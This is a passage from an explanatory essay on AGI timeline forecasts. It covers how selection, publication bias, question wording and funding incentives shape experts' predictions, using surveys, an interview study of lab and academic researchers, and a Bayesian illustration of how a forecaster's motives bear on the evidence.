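The groups differ, but every group except "others" favored dates 10 to 25 years ahead. The correction does not show that experts are more accurate, because it compares the groups' predictions with one another, not with actual events.

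Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions that had already failed resembled the rest. But a prediction made in 1970, for example, could have failed by 2012 only if it expected AI within 42 years, so the failed group was bound to contain mostly predictions that AI would arrive soon. Their more general argument, which does not depend on this data, is that experts tend to judge well when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody who predicts the date of AGI gets that feedback.

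Armstrong and colleagues repeated the mistaken claim in 2014, before anyone had noticed the error. Sarma and colleagues quoted it in 2026, ten years after Grace corrected it in a post, without mentioning the error.

### Who chooses to work on AGI

AI Impacts removed duplicates and doubtful entries from the database, which left 65 predictions. For those made since 2000, its *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives a median date of 2033 among people working specifically on AGI, 2051 among other AI researchers, 2031 among futurists and 2101 among everyone else. These medians come from just 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, six futurists and six others. AI Impacts had not checked whether the AGI researchers made their predictions earlier, which could explain part of the 18-year gap between them and other AI researchers.

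*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) found similar optimism in a survey of 21 participants at a 2009 conference on AGI. All but four were doing AI research. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that the median participant gave AI a 10% chance of passing a Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. By contrast, at a 2006 conference of AI researchers who mostly did not work on AGI, 41% of those surveyed said that computers would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. Simulating every aspect of human intelligence is harder than passing a Turing test, so comparing the two surveys exaggerates the difference in outlook.

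AI Impacts explains such gaps partly by selection. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, so the field would be optimistic even if working in it taught them nothing about dates. Suppose 900 equally well-informed computer scientists divide evenly among three forecasts, and the optimists are the most likely to join the field:

| Expected wait for AGI | Scientists | Share who join | Number who join |
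|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 300 | 30% | 90 |
| 40 years | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| 60 years | 300 | 5% | 15 |

Two-thirds of the new AGI researchers expect AGI in 20 years, compared with one-third of the original group, although nobody has changed their mind. Those who stay out of AGI research are only slightly more skeptical than the original group, because few people left it to become AGI researchers. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that this selection could make AGI researchers' predicted dates up to about two decades earlier than those of other AI researchers, whose own predictions could be several decades too early for the same reason.

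AI Impacts calls these upper limits on the effect of selection, because expertise could produce the same gaps. AGI researchers may expect AGI sooner because they know more about it. The 2009 participants agreed that superhuman AI would not arrive before the other milestones, but disagreed about whether AI would first pass a Turing test, match a third-grade pupil or do science worthy of a Nobel Prize. If their optimism came from shared knowledge, they would probably have agreed more about the order, so their disagreement is slight evidence for selection.

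But forecasters selected for their optimism can still be right, or even too cautious. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges talk for five minutes with a person and an AI at the same time, and the judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. A longer test would be harder to pass, but the 2009 participants' median date of 2040 already looks late.

Forecasters also select themselves when they decide whether to publish. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* argues that people volunteer predictions more often when they have a strong message to promote, while surveys also reach people who would not have volunteered one. In the cleaned database, public statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people, though the comparison is rough and some surveys showed no difference.

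Survey answers can depend on things unrelated to AI. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) analyzed forecasts from 296 researchers who had published at two leading conferences. Researchers asked how many years it would take for the probability to reach a given level gave timelines 57% shorter than those asked for the probability by a given year. Researchers with a first degree from Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those with one from North America, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when the analysis also accounted for question wording.

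### What each side gains

Sociologists who study technological expectations treat forecasts as ways to raise money and support as well as descriptions of the future. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, studied xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. They found that scientists could be cautious about their results as researchers but confident about the same work when they needed investment. Entrepreneurs could profit from an early rise in share prices, while investors and patients usually lost out if the treatment never worked.

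AI companies have the same incentive. A startup founder interviewed in 2025 pointed out that the leading laboratories have to raise perhaps $20 billion a year, and that this depends on managing investors' expectations. Short timelines also help recruit staff who want to take part in something historic. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that changes in AGI timelines often reflect funding cycles and competition between companies.

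One of its examples, Shane Legg's 2011 estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, is a poor fit because Legg had reached a similar date before he co-founded DeepMind and kept to it long after Google bought the company. Fundraising also can't explain the whole move toward earlier dates. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of experts, only one of which consists of company leaders, and finds that all five shortened their estimates in recent years.

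A self-interested forecast can also help make itself true. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of essays by leaders of AGI companies, takes this idea from *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006). Promising a technology attracts the investment and talent that make it more likely to arrive. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chip companies used it to plan their research because they expected their competitors to keep up with it. If the underlying method can work, a forecast that brings in $20 billion a year is more likely to come true than the same forecast with no money behind it.

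Skeptics have interests too. A writer known for doubting AI would lose authority by announcing that AGI is near. LeCun and Sutton have founded companies to build what they think language models lack, so they benefit if investors share their doubts. Organizations that warn about the dangers of AGI may want companies to slow down, but they still benefit when people believe AGI is close, because they attract more attention and donations.

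### Laboratories and universities

The best recent evidence on how these pressures work comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). In August and September 2025, Field and her colleagues interviewed 25 researchers about whether AI would automate AI research. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere. Most of the researchers still at those companies saw a clear path through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas.

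The academics described a culture that rewards doubt. A professor called skepticism "a cultural thing in academia", where people who don't criticize seem not to know enough. Another participant said that anyone who raises the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Managers at the companies encouraged staff to discuss that possibility. One former employee said people there were optimistic because they had watched AI overcome objections raised two and four years earlier. Others mentioned selection, since "deep believers" often leave universities for the companies. Skeptical participants said the companies answer to investors instead of reviewers and have good reason to exaggerate.

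Field and colleagues kept the participants anonymous, so the company researchers could not impress investors by sounding optimistic. This suggests most of them meant what they said, though their interests could still have influenced what they believed. The four former employees had mixed views. They might have become more objective after leaving, or left because they already had doubts.

The study is better at showing why researchers disagree than how many hold each view. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of them came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. One author identified the themes in the interviews, and Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts.

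Brown and Michael found that people close to the laboratory work on xenotransplantation were often the most aware of its uncertainties, while those further away were more inclined to believe the promises. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie had described a similar pattern, which he called the "certainty trough". In AI, by contrast, the people closest to the work seem to be the most confident, even in private. Skeptics who compare AGI with earlier overpromised technologies have to explain this difference, perhaps by arguing that people who already believe in AGI are more likely to go into the field.

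### What a motive can show

A forecaster's motive affects how much the forecast should change anyone's mind. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2035 and then hears one of these statements:

| Statement | Chance of hearing it if AGI will arrive by 2035 | Chance of hearing it if AGI will not | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An impartial expert says AGI will arrive | 80% | 20% | 63% |
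| An executive who needs investors says it will arrive | 95% | 90% | 31% |
| A critic known for doubt says it will not | 90% | 95% | 29% |

The executive would say almost the same thing whether AGI was near or far away, and so would the critic, so their statements barely change the estimate. But their statements are no reason to believe the opposite either. An executive's optimism would be evidence that AGI is far away only if executives were more likely to express optimism when it was far away than when it was near.

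In 2003, one of Brown and Michael's interviewees described xenotransplantation as being in a long decline and attributed its early promises to the need for investment. In 2024, surgeons first transplanted a genetically modified pig kidney into a living patient. The early promoters had exaggerated how soon this would happen, but their financial motives did not mean it was impossible.

Motives matter most when outsiders have to take a claim on trust. An AI company benefits if people believe that its model has proved a theorem, but that benefit hardly matters once independent programs have checked the proof. Anthropic's interests matter more for METR's estimate of how fast the company is progressing, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. But an employer's interests can't explain why, as Sarma and colleagues note, people with similar training in the same organization often disagree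 about timelines after looking at the same data.

People are more believable when they say something against their own interests. The participants in the 2009 survey would have been among the first to benefit from more money for AGI research. But when asked to imagine $100 billion a year in funding (or $1 billion on some forms, because of a typing error), they changed their predicted dates by only a few years, and several thought that so much money would slow the field down. Goertzel and colleagues reasonably took these doubts to be sincere. For the same reason, Altman's admission that the shift to an AI economy was slower than he had expected is better evidence than his confident forecasts.
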